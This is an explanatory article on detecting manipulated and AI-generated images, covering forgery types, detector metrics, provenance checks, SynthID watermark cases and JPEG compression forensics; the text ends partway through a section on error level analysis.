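# Detecting Manipulated and Forged Images in the Fight Against Visual Misinformation

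## What image forgery detectors report

Image forgery detection is the search for evidence that someone altered a photograph after it was taken, or that a computer model generated the entire image. Photo forgery is about as old as photography. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes a well-known portrait of Abraham Lincoln stitched together from two pictures, and a 2018 fake in which the American activist Emma González appears to tear up the US Constitution. A few years ago, a convincing forgery took skill with a program such as Photoshop and a lot of manual work, but current image models can make realistic edits from a typed prompt, as Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues note in *TGIF2* (2026).

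An *altered image* is a photograph whose content or appearance someone changed after capture, with any tool and for any purpose. A *generated image* is made entirely by a generative model, which is software trained on many existing images to produce new ones. Neither term implies dishonesty. A *misleading image* leads viewers to a false belief when paired with the claim attached to it, and it can be an unaltered photograph.

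### Kinds of forgery

The main kinds run from cut-and-paste work to pictures with no camera behind them.

| Kind | What the forger does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing | Pastes part of one picture into another | A politician, cut out of a rally photo, stands next to a convicted fraudster |
| Copy-move | Duplicates part of a picture within the same picture | A half-empty square fills up with repeats of the same people |
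| Removal | Erases something and fills the gap to match its surroundings | A former colleague vanishes from a group portrait |
| Retouching | Changes colour, brightness, contrast or fine texture | Darker tones make a column of smoke look heavier |
| Inpainting | Selects an area and has software, now usually a generative model, fill it with new content | A placard in a protester's hand becomes a rifle |
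| Editing by text instruction | Types a sentence telling a model what to change | "Flood the street" puts a dry road under water |
| Full generation | Types a description and receives an entirely new picture | A photograph-like view of an explosion that never happened |

These labels overlap. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *Amplifying Discrepancies*, count splicing, copy-move and removal as the primary categories, but removal is a goal, which a forger can achieve by copying nearby background over the unwanted object or by inpainting. For this reason, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFTBench*, label each of their 115,013 altered images twice, once for the technique and once for the intended change. Retouching has no clear boundary either. *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) puts small shifts of colour and contrast on the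 same scale as inserting whole objects.

Inpainting requires the user to mask the area to change, whereas instruction editing uses an instruction without a mask. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LocateEdit-Bench* that the mask leaves a boundary between old and new content, which makes the edit easier to find.

Generative edits also differ in how much of the original photograph they preserve, which matters a great deal for detection. According to Mareen and colleagues, the model takes in the whole photograph and generates a new picture, in which the chosen area has new content and everything else looks the same but has slightly different pixel values. Some programs then paste only the chosen area from the new picture into the original. This makes a *spliced edit*, in which all other pixels stay original. Other programs deliver the model's output unchanged, which makes a *fully regenerated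 edit*, in which every pixel is new although only one area has changed in meaning. The Adobe Firefly tool in Photoshop produced spliced edits when Mareen and colleagues used it in early 2024. Chat-based tools often regenerate the full picture by default, according to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025).

### What a checker may want to know

Someone checking a picture that is spreading online may have three questions:

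1. Did someone alter or generate this picture?
2. Where is the change, and how did the forger make it?
3. Does the picture mislead as presented?

Detectors help determine whether an image was manipulated, where, and, to a limited degree, how. A few methods give direct evidence of the technique used. In *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?*, Nandi and Natarajan (2026) built a detector that marks both the pasted area and the area it came from. Their example is a picture of a peaceful protest in which a forger has duplicated an act of violence. Marking only the duplicate would not show that it was copied from elsewhere in the same image.

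These tools cannot determine whether a picture misleads, mainly because of what they analyse. Detectors work almost exclusively on image content and leave out metadata, origin and context, as *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) points out. If someone posts a genuine photograph of a flood from 2019 as this morning's news, a detector that finds no alteration in it is correct. Such a photograph is an *out-of-context image*, a real picture with a false date, place, subject or event. Verdoliva makes the same distinction using a taxonomy from MediFor, a US Defense Department research programme on media forensics launched in 2016. Physical integrity covers features such as consistent shadows and perspective, and digital integrity covers the traces that cameras and software leave in the pixels. Semantic integrity is whether the picture fits its context and the evidence from related sources. Most detection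 methods test digital integrity.

*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the one attempt to go further and infer an edit's purpose from the picture alone. It points out that removing a warning sign and swapping a dessert are both edits, but only the missing sign matters if people believe the picture. Its model picks the most plausible use of an edit from seven classes, including humour, commerce and misinformation. The model agreed with the reference labels 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always choosing the most common class, and it did no better than that baseline on types of edit absent from its training. The labels came from two other AI models. These results are thin support for automating judgements about purpose, and knowing an edit's purpose would not establish whether the attached claim is true.

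### Heat maps and whole-image scores

A *forgery localiser* gives every pixel a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to an altered area, and displays the numbers as a heat map. Marking only the pixels above some value, often 0.5, turns the map into a mask. A *synthetic image detector* returns one number for the whole picture, the *forgery score*. The score is not by itself a probability that the picture is fake, even when a website shows it as a percentage.

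*EDGER* (Le-Phan, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the research literature as split in the same way, with one group of researchers classifying whole images and another marking regions. Some tools do both. Of the six localisers that *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates, three also return a verdict on the whole image. Of its five detectors for generated images, four return only that verdict. When a localiser has no whole-image score, *ForensicHub* uses the highest value in its map, so a single high-scoring patch on a genuine photograph is enough to flag the picture.

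A localiser relies on finding an area whose traces differ from those in the rest of the frame. Splicing and spliced edits create such an area. A generated image has none, since no part of it came from a camera, and a fully regenerated edit has largely lost the difference. A synthetic image detector looks for traces that a generative model leaves across the frame, so it tends to miss a small pasted patch surrounded by genuine pixels. Neither tool is well suited to detecting that a whole photograph has been brightened, because brightening creates no boundary and involves no generator.

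Detection methods developed in roughly the order in which the forgeries appeared. Researchers first designed tests by hand, each for one trace. In 2005, Popescu and Farid published a method based on the repeating pattern that a camera's colour filter leaves in every photograph, which Verdoliva lists among the first of its kind. Such tests work less well when someone recompresses, filters or regenerates the picture, according to *VAAS* (2025). Researchers then turned to neural networks that learn traces from large sets of forged examples and can output both a verdict and a map. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) names ManTra-Net, from 2019, as one of them. Meanwhile, researchers developed detectors for generated images, first for generative adversarial networks (an earlier type of image model) and later for the diffusion models that replaced them. Test collections have also grown, and Du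 and colleagues list one from 2006 with 180 forged pictures and one from 2023 with 1.35 million generated ones. The newest collections concentrate on generative edits of real photographs, such as the one Wu and colleagues assembled, which has 231,000 instruction edits.

### Measuring a whole-image score

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold and call everything above it fake. For example, a detector might give four genuine photographs scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and four fakes scores of 0.20, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four fakes, so its *true-positive rate* is 75%. It also flags one of the four genuine photographs, so its *false-positive rate* is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but makes the detector miss one more fake, so the true-positive rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate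 to 0%.

Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. In the example, the fake scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs of one fake and one genuine photograph, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

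AUC measures only ranking. If all eight scores were halved, the AUC would still be 0.81, but every picture would fall below 0.5, and a user who kept that threshold would catch no fakes. The best-scoring version of the model that Nguyen and colleagues trained shows a milder form of this problem. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on edits by the same program that supplied its training data, but its verdicts had a true-positive rate of only 60.1%, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. On their test of 1,950 edited and 1,950 genuine photographs, that means it caught about 1,172 edits, missed about 778 and wrongly flagged about 76 genuine photographs.

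AUC does have the advantage of not rewarding a detector simply for calling most images fake. In a test with three fakes for every genuine picture, a detector that calls everything fake has no skill but still gets 0.86 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Its AUC is 0.5 if it gives every image the same score. Mareen and colleagues chose AUC for their comparison after noticing that some detectors lean towards calling images fake.

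### Measuring a heat map

Researchers evaluate a localiser by comparing the pixels it marks with the pixels that were actually altered. If a forger altered 100 pixels and the localiser marks 80, 60 of them correctly, it has wrongly marked 20 pixels and missed 40.

- *Precision*, the share of marked pixels that are truly altered, is 60/80 = 0.75.
- *Recall*, the share of altered pixels that the localiser marks, is 60/100 = 0.60.
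- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.
- *Intersection over union*, or IoU, divides the correctly marked pixels by all pixels that are marked, altered or both: 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.50.

For any single mask, F1 and IoU can be calculated from each other, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or 1, so an F1 from one paper cannot be compared directly with an IoU from another.

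Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, is much less useful. If the example picture has 10,000 pixels, the localiser is 99.4% accurate, but a blank mask would be 99.0% accurate with an F1 of 0. In real tests on instruction edits, Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.1% for the localiser IML-ViT, but an F1 of 0.81 and a mean IoU of 0.69. Their Dice score for it is 0.75. Dice has the same formula as F1, so the difference probably comes from the averaging. They computed F1 over the pooled pixels of all images, where large edits dominate, while a mean taken image by image gives small edits equal weight.

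Most published F1 and IoU figures also leave out genuine photographs. Le-Phan and colleagues exclude them because they have no altered pixels to find, so IoU can only be 1 for a blank mask or 0 for a mask with even one marked pixel. Dou and colleagues also average over altered pictures alone. This is reasonable for comparing localisers, but a high F1 then describes performance only on pictures already known to be altered. A tool could mark convincing but false alterations on every genuine photograph without lowering its score.

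### Which output suits which forgery

Mareen and colleagues tested both kinds of tool on edits of 3,124 real photographs, made with six generative models. Where possible, they saved each edit in both a spliced and a fully regenerated version. The localiser CAT-Net, which relies on compression traces, averaged an F1 of 0.89 on the spliced edits and 0.02 on the fully regenerated ones. TruFor, which uses noise traces, fell from 0.75 to 0.14. Even on spliced edits, which suit localisers, five of the eight scored below 0.2.

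Synthetic image detectors showed the opposite strengths. Mareen and colleagues did not test them on spliced edits, because such detectors consistently fail on them. On fully regenerated edits, the best detector, B-Free, reached an AUC of 1.00 for two older Stable Diffusion models and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the newer FLUX.1 family, but it did not show where the edit was. Both kinds of detector can fail on edits made with newer tools. Nguyen and colleagues found that no released detector had an AUC above 0.58 on local and regional edits by the instruction-based editor Nano-Banana.

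When Dou and colleagues tested localisers on forgery techniques missing from their training, the errors were mostly altered areas left unmarked, with few false marks. Localisers return a blank heat map for an untouched photograph, but quite often also for a kind of forgery they were not trained on. Checkers rarely know in advance which kind of forgery they might be looking at, so they cannot rule out forgery from a blank map alone.

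## First checks: earlier copies, metadata and watermarks

Before running a detector, a checker should look for an earlier copy of the picture and for any record of its origin in the file. Both checks take minutes, and neither requires a guess about the kind of forgery. An earlier copy can also prove an alteration, because anyone can compare the two pictures and see the change, whereas a detector only infers a change from traces. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's watermark, points out that even a perfect detector would not establish a picture's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since.

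### Finding and comparing an earlier copy

In January 2026 the official White House account on X posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed, according to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026). Viewers could see the difference in her face by comparing the two images, without a forgery score.

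In that case the earlier copy was easy to find. Usually a checker has to use *reverse image search*, which searches with a picture instead of words. The search engine converts the picture into a list of numbers describing its visual content, then returns indexed pictures with similar lists. Moderate cropping, resizing or editing changes the numbers only a little, so searching with an altered picture often finds its source. Engines index different parts of the web, so it is worth trying several. If the full picture finds nothing, a crop of the background may work better, since the forger probably didn't change it.

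The list of matching pages and their dates is the useful part of the result. Google Lens, a widely used reverse search tool, may also show an AI-written overview, which is much less dependable. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches that the UK fact-checking charity ran on screenshots from misleading videos. For at least ten of the videos, the overview did not identify the problem.

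People crop and resize pictures when they share them, so a checker has to align two copies before comparing them closely. Image software can find details that appear in both copies, such as window corners or lettering, and calculate the shift, rotation and scaling needed to line them up. It then subtracts one picture from the other, pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel on a wall has a brightness of 120 in one copy and 122 in the other, while a pixel on someone's cheek has 140 in one and 95 in the other. Resaving a file easily produces a difference of 2, but not one of 45. In the resulting image, the altered area appears as a bright patch against a faint haze. A checker can also often spot the change by eye by placing the copies in two layers and flicking between them.

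The comparison is valid only if both copies come from the same exposure. If two photographers stood a metre apart, or one photographer took a burst of frames, the pictures will differ in many places even if neither was forged. To check whether the copies share an exposure, checkers can look for matching details that are unlikely to repeat between exposures, such as the folds in a sleeve or the position of a passer-by's foot.

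Subtraction also doesn't show which copy was altered. An earlier posting time is a clue, but a forger can post first. A wider crop or higher resolution is better evidence of an original, and the photographer's own file is better still. In the Levy Armstrong case, her attorney, who was at the scene, told The Intercept that she had not been crying. The White House did not dispute the alteration, and when asked about it, a spokesperson said, "The memes will continue."

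A failed search shows only that the engine found no similar picture in its index. The original may be on a private account, on a deleted page or still on the photographer's phone. A search can also fail because the image was generated and has no original, or because it is a genuine photograph posted ten minutes ago. If the picture supposedly shows a famous event in front of a large crowd, other people should have photographed the same moment, so the absence of any similar view is a reason for suspicion, though not proof.

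### Camera metadata

Digital cameras and phones write a block of information, called Exif metadata, into each photograph. It usually includes the device model, exposure settings, date and time, and sometimes the location. Editing programs often add their own names. A capture date two years before the supposed event strongly suggests that the photograph shows something else, and the name of an editing program shows that someone opened and saved the file in it. Neither is conclusive. A camera's clock may be wrong, free software can rewrite any of these fields, and many photographers use an editing program on every picture.

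Missing metadata means very little once a picture has circulated. Some social media sites remove it during upload (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026), and *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) cites documentation of the practice at Twitter and Facebook. Facebook did this to protect privacy, since location data can reveal where someone lives. A screenshot also lacks the camera's metadata because it is a new file. A checker who can reach the photographer should therefore ask for the original file, preferably as an email attachment.

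### Signed content credentials

Ordinary metadata is easy to fake because nobody vouches for it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for digitally signed metadata, called *content credentials*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the first consumer camera to include these credentials. Adobe's programs and several image generators also add them to images.

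The writing works as follows:

1. The camera, editing program or generator draws up a *manifest*, a list of statements about the picture's origin, its edits and any use of AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the underlying data change, and adds it to the manifest. This ties the manifest to one particular file.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key.
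4. It stores the signed manifest in the file.

To read the credentials, a verification program uses the certificate to check the signature and then recalculates the hash. A bad signature means that someone tampered with the manifest or that the wrong party signed it. A different hash means someone changed the file after signing.

These guarantees are narrower than the word "authenticity" suggests. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the specifications make only two security claims: verification programs can detect tampering with the credentials, and they can detect changes to certain bits of the file. Bits in an "exclusion range" can change without any warning. According to the same paper, some of C2PA's advocates have overstated what the technology delivers. A valid credential also doesn't make the picture's content true. If someone points a credential-writing camera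 at a fake on a screen, the camera will sign a valid record of having photographed it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes an even simpler trick, pasting the content credentials logo onto a picture without credentials. Only a verification program can show whether the picture has a signed manifest.

Missing credentials are uninformative for much the same reason as missing Exif data. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) sets out two conditions for treating a missing credential as suspicious: practically every picture, genuine or generated, would need credentials, and the sites that host pictures would have to preserve them. Neither condition is close to being met.

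### How SynthID writes and reads a mark

Stripping an image's metadata doesn't remove a pixel watermark, because the watermark is in the picture itself. Google DeepMind announced SynthID, its invisible watermark, in August 2023. Gowal and colleagues describe a system of two neural networks, an encoder that writes the mark and a decoder that reads it.

1. A generative model finishes an image.
2. The encoder makes small changes to pixels throughout the image, too faint for people to notice.
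3. Later, someone uploads a copy to a checking tool, and the decoder calculates a number from its pixels.
4. The tool reports a mark if the number is above a threshold.

The two networks learn their task together. In training, the encoder marks an image, software applies an everyday change such as cropping, compression or a colour filter, and the decoder has to tell the result from an unmarked image that has been through a similar change. In symbols, the training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average of

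ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is an image, τ is a random everyday change and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition on the right limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image to a small ε. Raising ε would make the mark sturdier but easier to see. To test invisibility, Gowal and colleagues had team members compare marked and unmarked versions side by side. They wanted the team members to pick out the marked one only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

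The mark can also contain a *payload*, a short hidden message that can, for example, identify which model made the image. The mark may become visible or break more easily in some pictures, such as black-and-white photographs, sparse drawings and logos with a few flat colours.

Google's engineers set the threshold after training to achieve a chosen false-positive rate. Gowal and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% in their published comparison, which covered a version available to partners. That figure is not a measured error rate for Google's public tool.

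Published tests of other watermarks suggest that such a rate may not hold for every kind of content. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) reports that a text watermark reader meant to flag 1% of unmarked text flagged 34% of computer code on average. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested four versions of TrustMark, an open image watermark. Depending on the version, the detector reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images in at least one of four readings. It reports a mark whenever error correction can turn the extracted bits into any valid message, which often happens by chance. Checking for one expected message, with at least 74 of 100 bits correct, gave no false matches on 85 unmarked images. Random bits would match that well about once in a million tries. TrustMark's error rates do not carry over to SynthID, which detects the mark separately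 from reading the payload, but they show how much the rate of false matches can depend on the reader's design.

A missing SynthID mark has many possible explanations. The forger may have used Photoshop or a generator without SynthID, or the picture may predate the watermark. Heavy compression or editing may have destroyed the mark, and some websites offer tools that supposedly remove it. The picture may also be a genuine photograph. Finding a mark is far better evidence, though *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that forgers can sometimes add a watermark to a picture where it does not belong.

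### Public watermark checkers in late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026. By then, it had marked more than 180 billion images and videos. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) described the site as a way to check for content made with Google's AI or with tools from its industry partners. In *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone to check for AI-made media*, Constantin (2026) listed those partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". The site is free but requires an account with Google, OpenAI or Apple.

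OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and runs its own checking page. Other companies use different marks, so a thorough check requires uploading the picture to several sites. The table draws largely on a summer 2026 overview by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) and includes a small test from eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

| Checker | Marks it reads | Whose output it covers | Reported misses and limits |
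|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | An earlier version missed a Google-made image photographed from a screen |
| OpenAI's verification page | SynthID and C2PA | OpenAI | Missed a screenshot of a ChatGPT image; cannot find marks in images from before OpenAI added them |
| Meta's checker | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Meta | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
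| TikTok's checker | C2PA and invisible watermarks | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | TikTok warns of misses when metadata or watermarks have degraded |

An older fact-check that found no SynthID mark may have covered only one company's output. In eWeek's July test, Google's chatbot Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's own model but missed one made with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's page missed images made with Gemini.

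### Fakes exposed by a watermark

In July 2026 an image of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, connected to medical tubes, spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because McConnell had been hospitalized on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the image. The watermark had survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026).

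Two later cases involved OpenAI's tools. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID mark to show that a picture of the British home secretary was generated. On 2 December, *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026), from the US fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported a SynthID mark in a picture that supposedly showed a US airport security officer. Lead Stories also reported that a commercial detector of generated images gave the picture 99.2%, that a welcome sign in it had a missing word, and that the shoulder patch was illegible. The post also seemed to confuse two agencies, since airport security staff screen passengers while customs officers process people entering the country.

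These cases show that a watermark can survive as an image circulates and quickly identify it as fake. They don't show how often the check misses a fake, because fact-checkers have little reason to report that they found no watermark.

### Contradictory and disputed results

Before October, Google directed people to Gemini if they lacked access to its test website. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* tells users to upload an image and ask whether Google AI made it. The watermark reader may miss a mark or find one that is not there. Using a chatbot adds other possible errors, because the chatbot may fail to call the reader, attach the result to the wrong file, or misreport it.

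The White House photograph is the best-known example of contradictory answers. Reporters at The Intercept gave Gemini the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version, and asked whether SynthID detected Google's AI in them. According to Gemini's response, all or part of the White House image and its copy was likely generated or modified with Google AI, and Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story reporting these results.

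A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result. The reporters asked Gemini again, and although their question again named SynthID, the answer did not mention it. The answer called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's version of the image and not the White House's. Less than an hour later, another Gemini answer cited SynthID and said the image was not made with Google AI. Google asked for the exact wording of the original question, which The Intercept had not saved, and never explained the discrepancy.

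The "authentic photograph" answer looks like a chatbot error, since Gemini apparently judged the picture without the watermark reader and described the wrong face. The other two answers are harder to interpret. Either the reader found a mark that was not there, or it later missed a real one, or Gemini misreported a result. A decoder with fixed settings should give the same result for the same file, so a misreport by Gemini is more likely, but Google could also have changed the reader between the two answers. The Intercept had no independent way to test for the mark, so it remains unknown whether Google's AI produced the tears, though Noem's copy leaves little doubt that someone added them.

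In July 2026, Lead Stories found a clearer chatbot fault, in which Gemini repeated its answer about one file when asked about the next. In *Warning*, Schenk describes a test with a self-recorded photograph and video, plus an image and a video made with Gemini. Schenk uploaded one genuine and one generated file to each of four separate chats, varying which came first, and asked about a SynthID mark after each upload. The error occurred in all four chats, so Gemini missed the mark on generated files uploaded second and reported one on genuine files uploaded second. Colleagues reproduced the error with other files.

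During each check, the screen briefly showed that Gemini was contacting a verification tool. Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results afterwards. The pattern supports this, because the answers depended on the order of the uploads and not on the pixels. Starting a new chat for every file avoided the problem. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. The fault does not obviously explain the White House case, where Gemini gave different verdicts on different files within a single answer.

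The most worrying report about Google's detector came on 21 October, two weeks after the public launch, when Full Fact (2026) said that the tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the fault was in the detector. The denials do not prove that the images were free of AI editing, because a politician may not know what a staff member or a phone app did to a picture.

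Georg Berg, a journalist and photographer, made an earlier complaint and had the original file. He had photographed four elderly men in traditional Swiss dress and used Adobe Lightroom to separate them from the background. SynthID labelled the picture as AI-generated, according to heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026). In a report to Google on 11 February 2026, Berg (2026) called this a systematic fault affecting high-resolution photographs edited with professional masking tools, which let a photographer adjust one area at a time. He also warned that automatic filters could end up rating careless snapshots as more trustworthy than careful journalism. This is one photographer's account, and the cause is uncertain, but comparing the picture with the camera's original file can resolve this kind of dispute.

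### What "made or edited with AI" covers

Even a correct SynthID result does not show what the AI changed. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", and Constantin notes that the tool does not distinguish between making and editing. If a newspaper uses an AI tool to sharpen a dim but accurate photograph of a fire, the picture can get the same result as one made with that tool to show a fire that never happened.

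This ambiguity also gives dishonest people a way to discredit a genuine photograph. They could ask an AI tool for a trivial edit, post the watermarked copy and cite the watermark as proof of fakery. An earlier copy without the watermark would expose the trick. Google's sample result also includes a warning that the file may have changed since the AI tool produced it. If a forger sharpens a protest photograph with AI and then rewrites a placard in an ordinary editing program, any surviving watermark comes from the harmless sharpening, because the placard edit adds none.

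## Finding splices and retouching from camera, compression and lighting traces

When a search finds no earlier copy and the file has no useful record of its origin, the pixels may still contain evidence of an edit. A camera processes every part of a photograph in much the same way, which leaves regular traces across the frame. Pasting or repainting one area usually disrupts the traces in that area, even if the edit looks perfect.

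A camera leaves traces at each stage of making a photo. The lens bends each colour by a slightly different amount, so faint coloured fringes appear towards the edges of the frame. The sensor adds random noise and a fixed pattern caused by small differences between its pixels. A mosaic of filters lets each pixel record only red, green or blue, and software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. The camera then usually saves the image as a JPEG, which shrinks the file by discarding fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.

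In *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2022), Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues tested these traces separately. They processed each of 1,000 raw photographs in two slightly different ways, then combined the two versions, using one inside a mask and the other outside it. The combined images look unaltered, so a tool can find the masked area only from its traces. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect map of that area and 0 means no better than guessing.

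| What differs inside the mask | Best specialised test | Best general-purpose tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the random noise | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Position of the colour-filter mosaic | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Method of estimating missing colours | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Position of the JPEG block grid | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| JPEG quality | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Two or more kinds of trace | 0.64 | 0.15 |

The best colour-filter and JPEG tests scored well on the traces they target and close to zero on the others, so a checker needs several tests. No tool did well on differences in random noise. These results call for caution because Bammey and colleagues developed the best specialised test in every row, and the general-purpose tools date from 2015 to 2020. The test set also had no genuine photographs, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate.

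### JPEG double compression

JPEG describes each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a flat tone to fine checks. The discrete cosine transform calculates a number, or *coefficient*, for the strength of each pattern. The program then *quantises* the coefficients by dividing each one by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. With a step of 5, a coefficient of 17 becomes 3.4, which rounds to 3. When the file is opened, the 3 is multiplied by 5, which gives 15 instead of 17. Lower quality settings use larger steps and so lose more detail.

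Suppose a camera used a step of 5 for one pattern, and a forger opened the picture, pasted something in and saved it with a step of 3. In the untouched area, the coefficients for that pattern were all multiples of 5 before the second save:

| Value after the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Rounded | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

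No coefficients from the untouched area fall in bins 1, 4, 6 or 9, so their histogram has gaps at regular intervals. If the pasted area came from an uncompressed or resized picture, its coefficients can have any value, and those of 3, 12, 18 or 27 fall into the gaps. In real pictures the gaps are less distinct, because opening a JPEG also rounds every pixel to a whole brightness level. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) shows the same kind of periodic pattern in a picture saved at quality 70 and then 90.

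*Image Forgery Localization via Block-Grained Analysis of JPEG Artifacts* (Bianchi and Piva, 2012) turned the pattern into a heat map. In the example, coefficients that would normally spread over five bins fall into only three, so each filled bin gets about 5/3 times its usual share. A coefficient in bin 2 is therefore about 5/3 times as likely after two saves as after one, while a coefficient in bin 1 points strongly to one save. The program estimates the first step size, then multiplies these ratios over several coefficients in each block. If six coefficients had the steps used here and all fell in filled bins, the result would be (5/3)⁶, or about 21 to 1 in favour of two saves.

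To test the method, Bianchi and Piva took 100 uncompressed photographs and made versions in which one half of each image had been saved twice and the other half once. When the first save was at quality 60 and the second at 90, the AUC, calculated over blocks rather than whole pictures, was 0.998. It was only 0.515 when the first save was at 90 and the second at 60, and 0.499, no better than guessing, when both were at 60.

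Both failures occur because the second save leaves no bins empty. When both saves use a step of 5, the values fill every bin, just as they do after a single save. If the first step is 3 and the second is 5, every bin again receives values, and the only trace is a slight unevenness in their counts. Resizing the picture between the two saves also defeats the method.

*Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes* (Korus, 2018) made a more realistic comparison, using 4,620 test pictures made from 220 careful forgeries. The forgeries included splices, copied areas, inpainting and subtle colour changes, so the results are relevant to retouching too. The second save was never at a lower quality than the first. At each method's best threshold, which a checker wouldn't know, the average F1 of the individual detectors ranged from 0.18 to 0.71. Combining the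 maps of several detectors that used windows of different sizes gave considerably better scores. Bianchi and Piva's method scored 0.50, while a simpler method that Bianchi and others published a year earlier scored 0.59. Most methods struggled when the two quality settings were close together or the first was near 100.

A pasted area may also keep the block grid of the picture it came from. If the forger places it at random, the old grid has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the new one. JPEG rounds many coefficients to zero, so a test called ZERO looks for the grid position that produces the most zeros. It scored 0.80 for grid position in the first table. Two older grid tests scored only 0.18 and 0.24 in Korus's comparison, but those forgeries contained no shifted grids, which left little for the tests to detect.

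Checking for double compression is a sensible first test for a large JPEG that nobody seems to have resized since the edit. The resulting map shows that two areas have different compression histories, but not which one was altered. In one of Bianchi and Piva's examples, a pasted pyramid had been compressed twice and its surroundings once. In another, a forged licence plate had been compressed once and the rest of the car twice. Both maps also had false marks, in a smooth sky and in bright reflections on the car's bonnet.

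Levecque, Butora and Bas (2024), in *Dual JPEG Compatibility*, use a stricter test that looks for blocks that the image's supposed JPEG processing could not have produced. A program searches for an input that would give exactly the observed block. If none exists, someone changed the block after compression. The method produces no false alarms if the checker knows the exact JPEG software and settings and has enough computing time. Checkers seldom know these details for a picture from the internet, and some searches end without an answer. Levecque and colleagues call their method a proof of concept.

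### Error level analysis

Error level analysis (ELA) is much easier to run, and free websites offer it. *A Picture's Worth* (Krawetz, 2008) describes the basic procedure of saving the picture again at a known JPEG quality, such as 95, and subtracting the new copy from the old one. Software then brightens the differences so that people can see them. Multiplying them by 20, for example, turns a difference of 1 brightness level into 20 and a difference of 6 into 120.

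The idea is that an area saved several times has already lost most of the detail that compression removes, so another save changes it little and it looks dark. Newly added material changes more and looks bright, but so do edges and texture in a genuine photograph. In a clear sky, nearly all the coefficients for fine detail are already zero and stay zero after another save. Lettering, hair and leaves have many large coefficients, and each one can shift when the program rounds it again.

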